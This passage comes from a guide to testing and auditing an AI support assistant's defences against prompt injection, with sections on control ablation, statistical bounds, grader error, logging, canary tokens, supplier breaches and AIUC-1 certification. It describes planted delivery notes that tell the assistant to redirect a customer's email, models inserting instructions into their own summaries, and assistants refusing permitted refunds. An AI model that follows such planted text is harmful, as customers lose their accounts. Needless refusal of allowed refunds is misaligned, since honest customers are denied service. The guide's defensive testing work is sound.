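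Public attack collections can make an assistant look more secure than it is. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that had failed against every closed model they tested. If a retailer ran these 95 against its supplier's closed model, they would probably all fail, but that would be very little evidence that the assistant is secure.

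The tester should report results for each entry point separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers typed directly to the model, but higher rates when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. A combined average would depend mostly on how many tests of each kind the tester ran.

### Testing ordinary service

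As in the gateway tests, an assistant that refuses everything shouldn't pass. AgentDojo measures whether agents complete their ordinary tasks and whether they resist attacks (Inspect Evals, *AgentDojo*). The retailer can pair each attack case with an ordinary one, such as the same broken-lamp request without the planted delivery note, and check that the customer gets the $32 refund. She should also get the refund she asked for in the attack case.

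Ordinary cases need to be run more than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related questions. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Getting all four questions in a group right four times each takes 16 correct answers, and the paper estimates that the same five models would do this for an average of 85.8% of the groups.

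The questions involved no tools, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the retailer can't apply these rates to refunds. But its assistant could easily be inconsistent with refunds too. Customers may describe a parcel that arrived broken in many ways, and an assistant that handles one wording once may fail on another wording, or on the same wording the next time. The tester should run each ordinary case several times in several wordings and report how many cases worked every time.

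Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, because all the questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time, but these refusals lowered its score for consistent answers from 67.4% to 63.0%. The retailer should also count a refusal as a failure when an honest customer asks for something the policy allows.

### Switching controls off

A failed attack doesn't show which control stopped it. The assessor may already have switched off a gateway check to find out whether the test for that check works. Doing the same with the whole assistant, one control at a time, shows how much each control contributes.

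Suppose the tester plants instructions in delivery notes 200 times, while a synthetic customer is signed in to web chat. The notes tell the assistant to change the customer's email address to one that the attacker owns. The synthetic customer never follows a confirmation link. The results might look like this:

| Controls in the test copy | Address-change calls | Changed addresses |
|---|---|---|
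| All on | 4 | 0 |
| Input filter off | 22 | 0 |
| System prompt rule removed | 5 | 0 |
| Confirmation from the old address off | 4 | 4 |
| Filter and confirmation both off | 22 | 22 |

The filter prevents most of the calls, and the confirmation link prevents the theft. The rule in the system prompt makes no clear difference, since the difference between four and five calls in 200 could easily be due to chance. A reader who saw only the first row would have credited all three measures.

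The last row is there because two controls may stop the same attack. If the tester switches off only one, the other still stops the attack, so both can look useless. Trying every combination takes too long with more than a few controls, but the tester should at least try switching off both controls in the pairs that protect against the worst harms.

Comparing attack success rates with and without safeguards can also expose a weak control that seems to be working. When Anthropic tested its browser assistant, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with an older set, and 1.4% with an improved set. Without the 8.0% baseline, the 7.6% rate might have been credited to the older safeguards.

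### When one success settles the matter

The claim in row 1 of the matrix is that no refund or address change reaches another customer's account. A single changed address refutes it, even if the other 9,999 attempts failed. The tester first checks that the copy had the right settings, then reports the claim as false. Reporting a success rate of 0.01% makes no sense, because an attacker who finds the same gap can use it repeatedly.

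An attack that succeeds once counts as a success, even if it fails when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. The tester should save the full record of every attempt, because the engineers may need it to find a fault they can't reproduce.

A long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that an enforced control works, because the model may never have made the forbidden call. Confidence in the control has to come mostly from the direct gateway tests and a review of the control's code.

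A probabilistic control, such as a filter claimed to catch 90% of attacks, can miss an attack and still work as claimed. The tester therefore has to estimate how often it misses attacks and state how uncertain that estimate is.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose 300 independent attempts produce no success. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)^300

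If an assistant follows one planted instruction in 100, its chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So when a test of 300 attempts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For *n* attempts without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such attempts.

An attacker can also make many attempts. At a true success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

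| Clean independent attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The second row corresponds to a real result, the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%.

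When some attacks succeed, the observed success rate must be below the claimed limit to support the claim. Suppose the retailer claims that the model follows at most 2% of planted instructions, and a test finds six successes in 300 attempts. The observed rate is exactly 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the true rate could plausibly be above the limit. To support the claim at the 95% level, a test of 300 attempts can have at most one success.

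The bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate for some population of attacks, which the tester has to define. If the 3,000 clean attempts were all automated rewrites of last year's attacks, the 0.1% bound applies only to such rewrites. It would not cover new attacks like CAISI's. At five minutes each, 3,000 attempts would take skilled people 250 hours, so the tightest bounds will usually apply to the least inventive attacks. The retailer should report the automated and human results separately.

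### Repeated attempts in practice

CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect an attacker's success rate. It took five harmful tasks, such as sending a login code to a stranger, and attempted each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

The average success rate reached only 80% after 25 attempts because the tasks differed a great deal, and some of the attacks hardly ever worked however often CAISI repeated them. If every task had had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates what an attacker can gain by repeating the same attack. But real attackers change their wording, and the formula may be more accurate for someone who tries 100 different attacks.

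An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks succeed. CAISI found a high success rate for running a malicious program and a low one for stealing large files, but notes that a theft this serious shouldn't be ignored just because its success rate is low. The retailer should likewise report stolen accounts and misleading replies in separate rows.

A report should give the number of attempts alongside each success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score used the best of 392 responses for each goal, while the second used only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

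The competition results can also look very different depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. The success rate per attempt measures how often a random attempt works, but the number of scenarios broken is more relevant to a retailer that may face a patient attacker.

### Why 30 prompts repeated ten times are not 300 tests

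A tester with 30 attack prompts may run each one ten times and report 300 attempts. If none succeeds, the 1% bound applies only if the ten runs of each prompt are independent. If a prompt that fails once always fails, the tester has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%. The correct bound is usually between these two figures.

The results of Kelly and colleagues suggest that repeating a question can add very little information. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a question correctly 97.8% of the time on one try. If its tries were independent, it would get the same question right four times in a row about 91.5% of the time. The measured figure was 97.5%, so the model's result on a question was nearly always the same on every try. Changing the question gave the researchers much more information, because for the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failure on the other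 three in its group.

Repeating prompts has some value, because attacks may be less predictable than simple questions, as the failed reruns in the competition suggest. But 300 different prompts are much better than 30 prompts run ten times. Even then, 300 rewrites of a single attack may all fail for the same reason, for example because the filter detects the trick they share.

When some attacks succeed, software can estimate the uncertainty in the success rate by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related attempts at random, each with all its repeats and variants, and measuring how much the rate varies between draws. Kelly and colleagues do this with groups of questions, and *PACE* (2026), a study of defences for agents, does it with groups of attacks that share a task. The method fails when every attempt has the same result. If no attack succeeds, for example, every draw gives a rate of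 0%, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty. In that case, the cautious choice is to count only the distinct attacks and use the upper bound on the success rate for that number.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The tester can query the database to check whether an address changed, but deciding whether a reply misled a customer takes judgment. With thousands of replies, the tester will probably use an automated grader, either a list of phrases to search for or another language model.

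*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders in Garak, the scanner that Moulton and colleagues used to compare three controls. For each attack category, it had two graders score the same replies to the same attacks. The graders disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Changing the grader could raise or lower the reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points. This is another reason for caution about the attack counts in Moulton and colleagues' comparison.

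Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. If *α* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader catches and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. In 3,000 attempts, it flags 27 of the 30 real successes and about 59 failures, so the reported success rate is 2.9%. About two thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. The grader's mistakes distort the reported rate most when few attacks succeed, because there are more failures to flag wrongly.

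Repeated attempts make this worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) criticises the common practice of counting an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of its outputs. With 25 outputs per attack and the same 2% error rate, an attack that never works would have about a 40% chance of being counted as successful, if the errors are independent.

A grader that misses successful attacks can also make the assistant look safer than it is. If the grader catches only half of them and flags nothing in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2% instead of 1%.

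Comparisons between models need particular care because a grader may handle one model's style better than another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, but a grader that is 80% accurate on both reports rates of 46% and 60%. A retailer choosing between two models should measure the grader's errors on each.

A person reads every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 unflagged replies and find no missed attack, up to 1% of the unflagged replies could still be successful attacks. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would mean reading about 3,000 replies with no missed attack, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. Where possible, the retailer should word its claims so that it can check them by querying the account database or the payment software.

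## Logs and records that show a control is working

Records from live use show whether a control kept working after it passed a test. Suppose the tool gateway refuses every hostile call in a test on 3 November. On 12 November the login system fails, and an engineer switches off the ownership check so that customers can still get refunds. Nobody switches it back on. The test result is still accurate for 3 November, but it no longer describes the assistant that customers use.

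Company auditors also treat design and operation separately. In the US auditing standards that Justia (2010) reproduces, control risk is the risk that a company's controls won't prevent or detect a misstatement in time, and it depends on how effective the controls are in both design and operation.

### What to record for each tool call

The gateway should record every tool call, including calls that it refuses and calls that only read data. A stranger who reads someone's order changes nothing in the database, so the record may be the only trace. For the $400 coffee machine, the complete record might look like this:

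| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 118204 | Gateway |
| Time | Call at 14:02:11 on 18 November 2026; payment at 14:31:07 | Gateway; payment software |
| Conversation | C-90417, web chat, customer 552081 signed in | Chat software; login system |
| Acting identity | Staff account S-17 | Payment software |
| Model and prompt version | The dated model name in the supplier's response; system prompt 31 | Assistant's software |
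| Content sources | Two customer messages; help article 212, version 9; order 73310 with its delivery note | Assistant's software |
| Requested arguments | Order line 73310-2; reason: "arrived with a cracked tank" | Model |
| Values the server fixed | $400.00, to the card that paid | Gateway; payment software |
| Rule applied | Refunds above $50 need approval (rule set 12) | Gateway |
| Decision | Held at 14:02:11; allowed at 14:31:06 | Gateway |
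| Approver | S-17, who decided in 94 seconds | Approval software |
| Result | $400.00 paid, payment P-661930 | Payment software |

The logged content sources help the retailer trace problems found later. For example, if an editor discovers that a public question contained a false phone number, the retailer can list every conversation in which the model read that version of the question.

The requested arguments are the only part of the record that the model wrote. The gateway should store them exactly as received, including any it rejects, because an unexpected account number may be the first sign of an attack. The stated reason shows what the model requested, but it doesn't prove that the tank was cracked.

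The model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't proof that a control worked either. An attacker may have written part of the context the explanation is based on, and the model can't observe what the gateway or the payment software did. Willison describes how OpenAI found that models in training were adding instructions for themselves to the summaries they write when the context gets too long. If the retailer kept such summaries as its log and used another model to review them, that model might follow the instructions.

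### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the data that software records about its own operation, and the retailer can use them for some of these logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, including calls that lead the model to request a tool. A span is the record of one operation from start to finish. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, also from OpenTelemetry, covers agents.

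The conventions for model calls still have the status "Development", and field names do change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the changes in each release. Version 1.37, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. After an upgrade, a saved security query that uses the old name could return nothing, which is easy to mistake for a sign that there are no problems. The retailer should therefore regularly run each saved query on a test record that the query should find.

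OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the name of the model that generated the response, which may differ from the name the retailer requested if the supplier uses that name for whichever version is newest. The document makes recording messages optional, and its example puts the tool's name and arguments in the messages. A retailer that leaves messages out for privacy therefore needs the gateway to record the arguments.

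These spans can't replace the gateway's record, because they describe a model call from the caller's side. The retailer also has to add fields for its own rules, such as the $50 threshold. Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of spans to save money, which is enough to measure delays but not to check that every refund had permission.

### Keeping the assistant away from its log

An attacker who takes over the assistant should not be able to erase the evidence. The assistant therefore gets no tool or credential that can change the log. The gateway's credential can add records but not edit or delete them, and the log store runs under an account that the gateway's engineers don't control.

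The gateway should save its decision before it passes a call on. If it can't save the decision, it should refuse the call and hand the case to staff. Otherwise someone could overload the log and then collect refunds without leaving a record.

The log store can also make later changes visible with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. For record *r*ₙ, the store calculates

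*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

so each fingerprint depends on every earlier record. Anyone who alters record 500 has to recalculate all the fingerprints after it. Someone with full control of the store could do that, so the store should send its latest fingerprint every day to a system outside that person's reach. The fingerprints can't reveal a record that the gateway never wrote.

The tester tries to edit, delete and backdate a log record, first with the assistant's credentials and then with the gateway's. The tester also sends a chat message laid out like a log entry and checks that it stays inside the message field.

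### Comparing independent records

Suppose the payment ledger lists 2,400 refunds by the assistant in November, but the gateway log lists only 2,391 that the gateway allowed. Either the gateway allowed the other nine and their records are missing, or they reached the payment software without going through the gateway.

If nine payments in the ledger have no matching gateway record, the record numbers help explain why. If nine numbers are missing from the sequence, the gateway probably made the decisions and the records got lost. If the sequence has no gaps, the gateway probably never handled those payments. The ledger should also show which server sent each payment and which credential it used.

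Comparing totals is only a start, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If three permissions never led to a payment, only 2,388 permissions have a matching payment, so 12 payments need explaining instead of nine. The retailer should match the records one by one, using a reference number that both systems store.

| What the comparison finds | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| A payment without a permission | A missing record, or a route around the gateway |
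| A permission without a payment | The payment failed, or it falls in the next month |
| Two payments for one permission | The software retried, and the payment system didn't recognise the repeat |
| A different amount or card | Something changed the call after the gateway's decision |

The gateway log and the payment team's monthly report have to be independent. If the team builds the report from the log, the two will match no matter how many refunds bypassed the gateway. One person also shouldn't be able to edit both.

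A computer can do the comparison in seconds, so the retailer can run it every night. The retailer would then find the first unexplained refund the next morning instead of finding nine at the end of the month.

### A query for misdirected reset links

The second query looks for password-reset links that went to an address not on file. It needs the mail log and a history of each account's email addresses:

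```
for each password-reset link in the mail log:
    old_address = address on file 24 hours before the link went out
    # for a newer account, the address given at registration
    if the link went to any other address:
        report the account, both addresses and the time
```

The 24 hours matter because an attacker may change the address on the account and then request the link. A query that used the current address would find that the two matched and report nothing. The 24-hour query also reports honest customers who change their address and forget their password on the same day, but the retailer can check those few cases by hand.

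In the Meta case, the takeovers went on for about six weeks. If Meta's mail log and address history held the necessary details, a daily query like this could have found the first successful takeovers within a day. It would have worked whether the cause was prompt injection or an ordinary bug, because it doesn't rely on the conversation.

### How auditors test operation

Financial auditors have long had to decide whether a control worked all year or only on the day they visited. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' internal controls, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry (which is never enough on its own), observation, inspection of documents, and repeating the control.

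An assessor can use inquiry, observation and inspection to check the claim that no refund above $50 goes out without a named employee's approval. For inquiry, the assessor asks the support manager how approvals work and what staff did the last time the approval software failed. For observation, the assessor sits beside an approver for an hour, though people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. For inspection, the assessor compares refunds above $50 in the ledger with the approvals on record.

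To repeat the control, the assessor applies the returns policy to the facts that were on the approver's screen, without looking at the approver's decision, and then compares the two results. Software can repeat the gateway's ownership check on every call, using the login system's own records to establish who was signed in. This can catch an error that inspection would miss, such as an "ownership check passed" log entry next to the wrong customer's account.

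### When a sample is enough

An assessor who can't examine everything takes a random sample. With 60 items and no exceptions, the 95% upper bound on the exception rate in a large population is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The calculation is the same as for an attack test in which no attack succeeds. The retailer makes about 6,300 automatic refunds a quarter, so even if a sample of 60 contains no improper refunds, there could have been about 300 that quarter, worth up to $15,000. One improper refund in the sample would raise the upper bound on the improper share from about 5% to nearly 8%.

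The assessor has to draw the sample of refunds from the payment ledger, because a refund that bypassed the gateway has no entry in the gateway log.

Even a sample from the ledger will usually miss rare failures. If nine of November's 2,400 refunds bypassed the gateway, the nightly comparison would find all nine, but a random sample of 60 would have about an 80% chance of containing none of them.

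The retailer should therefore check every item when software can do the comparison, as it can with refunds, reset links and transcript recipients. It should also check every item when one exception would be serious or there are only a few items, and both are true of the email addresses that staff change by hand. Sampling is still useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether an editor was right to approve a help article. Planted requests are better than sampling for measuring how well staff judge refunds, because the assessor knows the right answer in advance.

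### Regular calls that the gateway must refuse

If the log shows no refused address changes in November, the check may have been off since the 12th. The retailer can test for this by regularly sending harmless calls that the gateway should refuse.

Every hour, a small program signs in as test customer A and sends the live gateway a request to change test customer B's email address. The retailer owns both accounts and the new address, so no real customer is harmed if the request succeeds. A separate monitoring system raises an alert if the gateway allows the request, or if no refusal appears in the log within five minutes. This system must be separate because a crashed gateway can't send an alert.

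The monitoring system should also check that the gateway refused the call for the expected reason. If customer A has already made the one address change request allowed that day, the gateway will refuse the next call because of that limit, even if the check for extra arguments has stopped working. As in the earlier gateway tests, the program should also send one call a day that the gateway ought to allow.

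The retailer can also monitor ordinary refusals, but a day without any suggests a fault only if refusals are normally common. If they occur independently at an average of *λ* a day, the chance of a day with none is e^−*λ*. At an average of 20 a day, a day with none is practically impossible unless something has broken, but at an average of one a day, 37% of days would have none even with everything working.

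Hourly test calls would have exposed the switched-off ownership check within about an hour. But they cover only the routes and accounts they use, so the retailer needs a call for each important rule in each channel. The gateway also has to treat the test accounts like any others. If an engineer got tired of seeing the refusals in the log and wrote a special rule for those accounts, the calls would test only that rule.

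### Planted values that reveal a leak

The gateway's records don't cover what happens to data after it leaves the retailer. If someone copies the assistant's context at the company that runs the model, the retailer's systems won't record it. A canary token can reveal some of these leaks. It is a piece of false data, such as a password or a web address, that is planted in only one place and has no legitimate use. If anyone uses it, someone or something must have read the data that contained it.

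Thieves sometimes use stolen credentials almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that a decoy computer gave a visitor 17 sets of planted Amazon cloud credentials on 29 August. Within ten seconds, somebody was trying to run a model with them.

HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, applied the idea to AI suppliers on a much larger scale. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how he planted trackable values in about two million prompts sent to AI services between July and November 2026. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts.

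The planted values exposed breaches at three companies that run models for others. The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest. In late October, Moore's team sent one company a couple of hundred keys, each in only one request, and the thief took every request sent during the short periods when the team was sending them. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying requests as they arrived. The company's records of completed model calls would not have shown this copying.

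Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, under which the supplier shouldn't store prompts. That setting doesn't stop someone from copying a prompt in transit. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such suppliers, removed three suppliers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) also reports that the company is adapting Moore's method to run similar checks continuously.

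A visit to a planted link is harder to interpret than the use of a planted key. The Hacker News reports that one Chinese AI lab, which Moore doesn't name, opened links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news summary in Chinese, reports the Chinese developer MiniMax's explanation that its security monitoring had logged links from requests forwarded by other services and opened some of them automatically. That is less alarming than theft, but some of the affected requests had zero-retention status, so some of those services' customers still didn't get the data handling they had chosen.

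The retailer can copy the method by inventing customers with email addresses used nowhere else. It puts one address only in the order database, another only in the conversation log, and a third only in a prompt to the model supplier. Prompts normally end up in the conversation log too, so the retailer has to keep this one out. If a message then arrives at the third address, the leak was probably at the supplier or on the way there. An email address is safer to plant than a key because, according to the matrix, the context never contains a key.

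A lack of messages to the invented customers is weak evidence that the order database hasn't leaked, because a thief may copy all of it and never write to them. Moore's keys were more attractive to a thief, but the method still found only leaks in which somebody used what they had read.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

A complete log helps the assessor, but it is also valuable to attackers. A year of the example assistant's logs would contain 480,000 conversations, many of which include names, addresses and purchases.

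Security incidents exposed text stored by several AI companies in 2026. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an intruder retrieved chat history, settings and logs from 18 customer agents, and that the logs had also exposed two other customers' access keys. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a breach at a supplier exposed conversations from another company's product. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns customer prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had kept samples for software testing, and its coding agent published a credential that gave access to them. The samples included five credentials that researchers had planted.

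People with permission also read stored conversations. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. A customer explaining why she needs a refund may mention an illness or a divorce, and an engineer investigating a slow tool call has no reason to read that.

The retailer can reduce the privacy risk by keeping two logs. One records each tool call. It contains references and decisions but little free text, so the retailer might keep it for 13 months. The other holds the full conversations in a separate store, which fewer people can read. The retailer records every access to that store and deletes the conversations much sooner.

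A reasonable limit is 90 days, with longer storage for conversations that a control has flagged or that staff are investigating. A 30-day limit would keep the store to about 40,000 conversations, but the earliest evidence of a breach as long as Meta's would be gone before anyone looked for it. A 90-day limit raises the total to about 120,000, and even that would not have covered the earliest breach in Moore's study if the company learned of it in November.

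The retailer can delete conversations and still keep a log that nobody can edit if the log stores only a fingerprint of each conversation. Deleting a conversation then leaves the chain of fingerprints intact, and while the text exists, the assessor can check that nobody has changed it. The fingerprint should depend on a secret key as well as the text. Otherwise someone could work out a short message, such as an order number, by calculating the fingerprints of guesses until one matched.

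To test deletion, the assessor creates a conversation containing an invented word and searches for that word after 91 days. The search should cover backups, the monitoring system and any exports that staff have made, because copies often remain there after the original is gone from the main store.

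## Reaching a verdict: supplier evidence, remaining risk and when to assess again

The retailer can test its own tool gateway and search its own logs, but it can't inspect the companies that run the model, chat software, email service and payment software, including their code and how they store the keys to the retailer's systems. The assessor therefore has to limit the harm a supplier's failure could do to the retailer, and judge whatever evidence the supplier is willing to share.

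### How a chat supplier's tokens exposed its customers

In August 2025, many companies had Drift, a chat product from the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites. They had connected it to other systems, such as the Salesforce databases that held their customer records and support cases. Each connection used an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password. Anyone with a copy of the token can use it unless the receiving system also checks something else.

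Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that an attacker got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. According to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, Salesloft did not say how the attacker got into the GitHub account. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems and then searched it for passwords and access keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

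The attacker never had to fool the chatbot, so a customer's prompts, filters and attack tests would have made no difference.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own breach. The attacker first logged in on 12 August, looked around for several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut off the stolen tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not hear about the theft until 23 August. It then found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, because customers sometimes paste them into support requests.

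### Limiting what a stolen token can do

The attacker also tried a stolen token on Okta, a company that sells login software. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta's Salesforce system accepted the token only from approved internet addresses. Drift had published the addresses it used, so other customers could have set the same restriction. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't, because the work is manual and needs help from every supplier. Some suppliers don't offer the option.

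The retailer's chat software supplier holds a similar token, which can read conversations and look up customers' accounts. The assessor can test that token's controls with a second token that has the same settings but can access only invented customers' accounts.

| Control | What it limits | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the token only from the supplier's addresses | Use of a stolen token from anywhere else | Use the test token from another address |
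| Bind the token to a secret key in the supplier's software | Use of a copied token without the key | Send the token without the key |
| Narrow permissions | What a thief can read or change | Request data that the chat software doesn't need |
| Short life | How long a stolen token works | Use an expired token, then try to renew it |
| Alerts for new addresses and large exports | How long a theft goes unnoticed | Export invented records from an unusual address |
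| Revocation by the retailer | How long it takes to cut the supplier off | Revoke the token and time it, including in open sessions |

None of these is enough alone. The address restriction fails if the attacker works from the supplier's own servers, and the Drift attacker did get into that environment. The secret key doesn't help if a thief finds it next to the token. A short life still leaves a thief time to take a lot of data. The retailer's keys expire after 24 hours, and the Cloudflare export took three minutes. Narrow permissions are the most dependable of the six, because they reduce the loss however the thief got in.

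Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic should come from its known IP addresses. An alert for new addresses could have exposed the attacker's login at Cloudflare on 12 August, five days before they took the support cases.

Similar thefts have followed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes one that began in October 2025 with tokens from Gainsight, another software supplier. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, reports that a breach at the business intelligence company Klue affected at least five security companies.

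Suppose the retailer's test token works from a laptop on a home connection. The retailer switches on the address restriction on 1 December and repeats the test, and the token no longer works. The retailer now has design evidence for the new restriction, but not yet operating evidence.

### What SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 examine

Suppliers rarely let each customer run its own tests, but they may offer an audit report or a certificate. Buyers of support software are most likely to see three of these, each covering different things. Intercom, which sells the support assistant Fin, holds all three.

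| | SOC 2 | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The supplier's general controls over customer data | The supplier's system for managing AI | One AI agent or product |
| Typical question | Do former employees lose their access? | Does somebody assess the risks of each AI system? | Can an attacker make the agent call a tool it shouldn't? |
| Result | An independent auditor's report | A certificate from an accredited body | A certificate from AIUC, with an audit report |
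| Timing | Usually every year | Three-year cycle with annual checks | Annual audit, with technical tests at least every three months |

A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a stated period, so it is more useful to the retailer. But if that period ended on 30 June, the report doesn't cover November.

Of the three, only AIUC-1 involves attacking the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. Much of what has been published about AIUC-1 comes from companies that hold the certificate or sell audits for it.

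AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund to show how one requirement works. Requirement D003 covers restrictions on tool calls, and D004 covers outside tests of them. The paper is AIUC's July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

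| Part of AIUC-1 | Evidence | What the retailer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that authorise and validate tool calls | Whether they refuse customer A's call for customer B's order |
| D003.2 | Limits on the rate or value of transactions | Whether the retailer's own limits are on |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | Whether they match the payment ledger |
| D003.4 (optional) | Human approval for sensitive actions | How many false claims the approvers miss |
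| D004.1 | An outside test that attempts unauthorised actions | How many attempts there were, and how many succeeded |

The evidence for a requirement can be weaker than its wording suggests. For one check that detects misuse, myctrl.tools' *Establish AI acceptable use policy* lists a screenshot of the code, the configuration or the monitoring system as typical evidence, but such a screenshot isn't evidence that the check operates.

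The certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the supplier must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. A supplier that changes its model the day after a test could therefore run the new model for almost three months before the next required test.

### The conflict of interest in AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, regards this combination of roles as the most important question about the scheme. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and the supplier chooses which one to hire. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, adds in *What is AIUC-1?*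 (2026) that AIUC's team helps applicants fix gaps before testing them.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates the opposite incentive. If AIUC certifies a weak agent and the agent causes losses, AIUC has to bear them, which rating agencies did not have to do.

That incentive is real but probably weaker than it sounds. It depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays, and according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with one of the founders, the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London. An insurer can also make money on a risky agent by charging more. And it is concerned with insured losses, but nobody may ever file a claim for the stolen accounts that matter to the retailer's customers.

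AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says a certificate should inform a company's judgement, not replace it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". The retailer can reasonably treat an AIUC-1 report as evidence that someone tested the supplier's agent by attacking it, and still run its own tests on the most important tools.

### What to ask the supplier for

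The retailer should ask for the full report, because the certificate alone leaves out most of what it needs to know.

| Ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The agent covered | AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what to submit |
| The tools it had during the tests | An agent without a refund tool can't fail a refund test |
| The versions of the model and the standard | Either may have changed since |
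| The data flows covered | Conversations may pass through companies outside the audit |
| The exceptions found, and what happened to them | A supplier can pass with several open problems |
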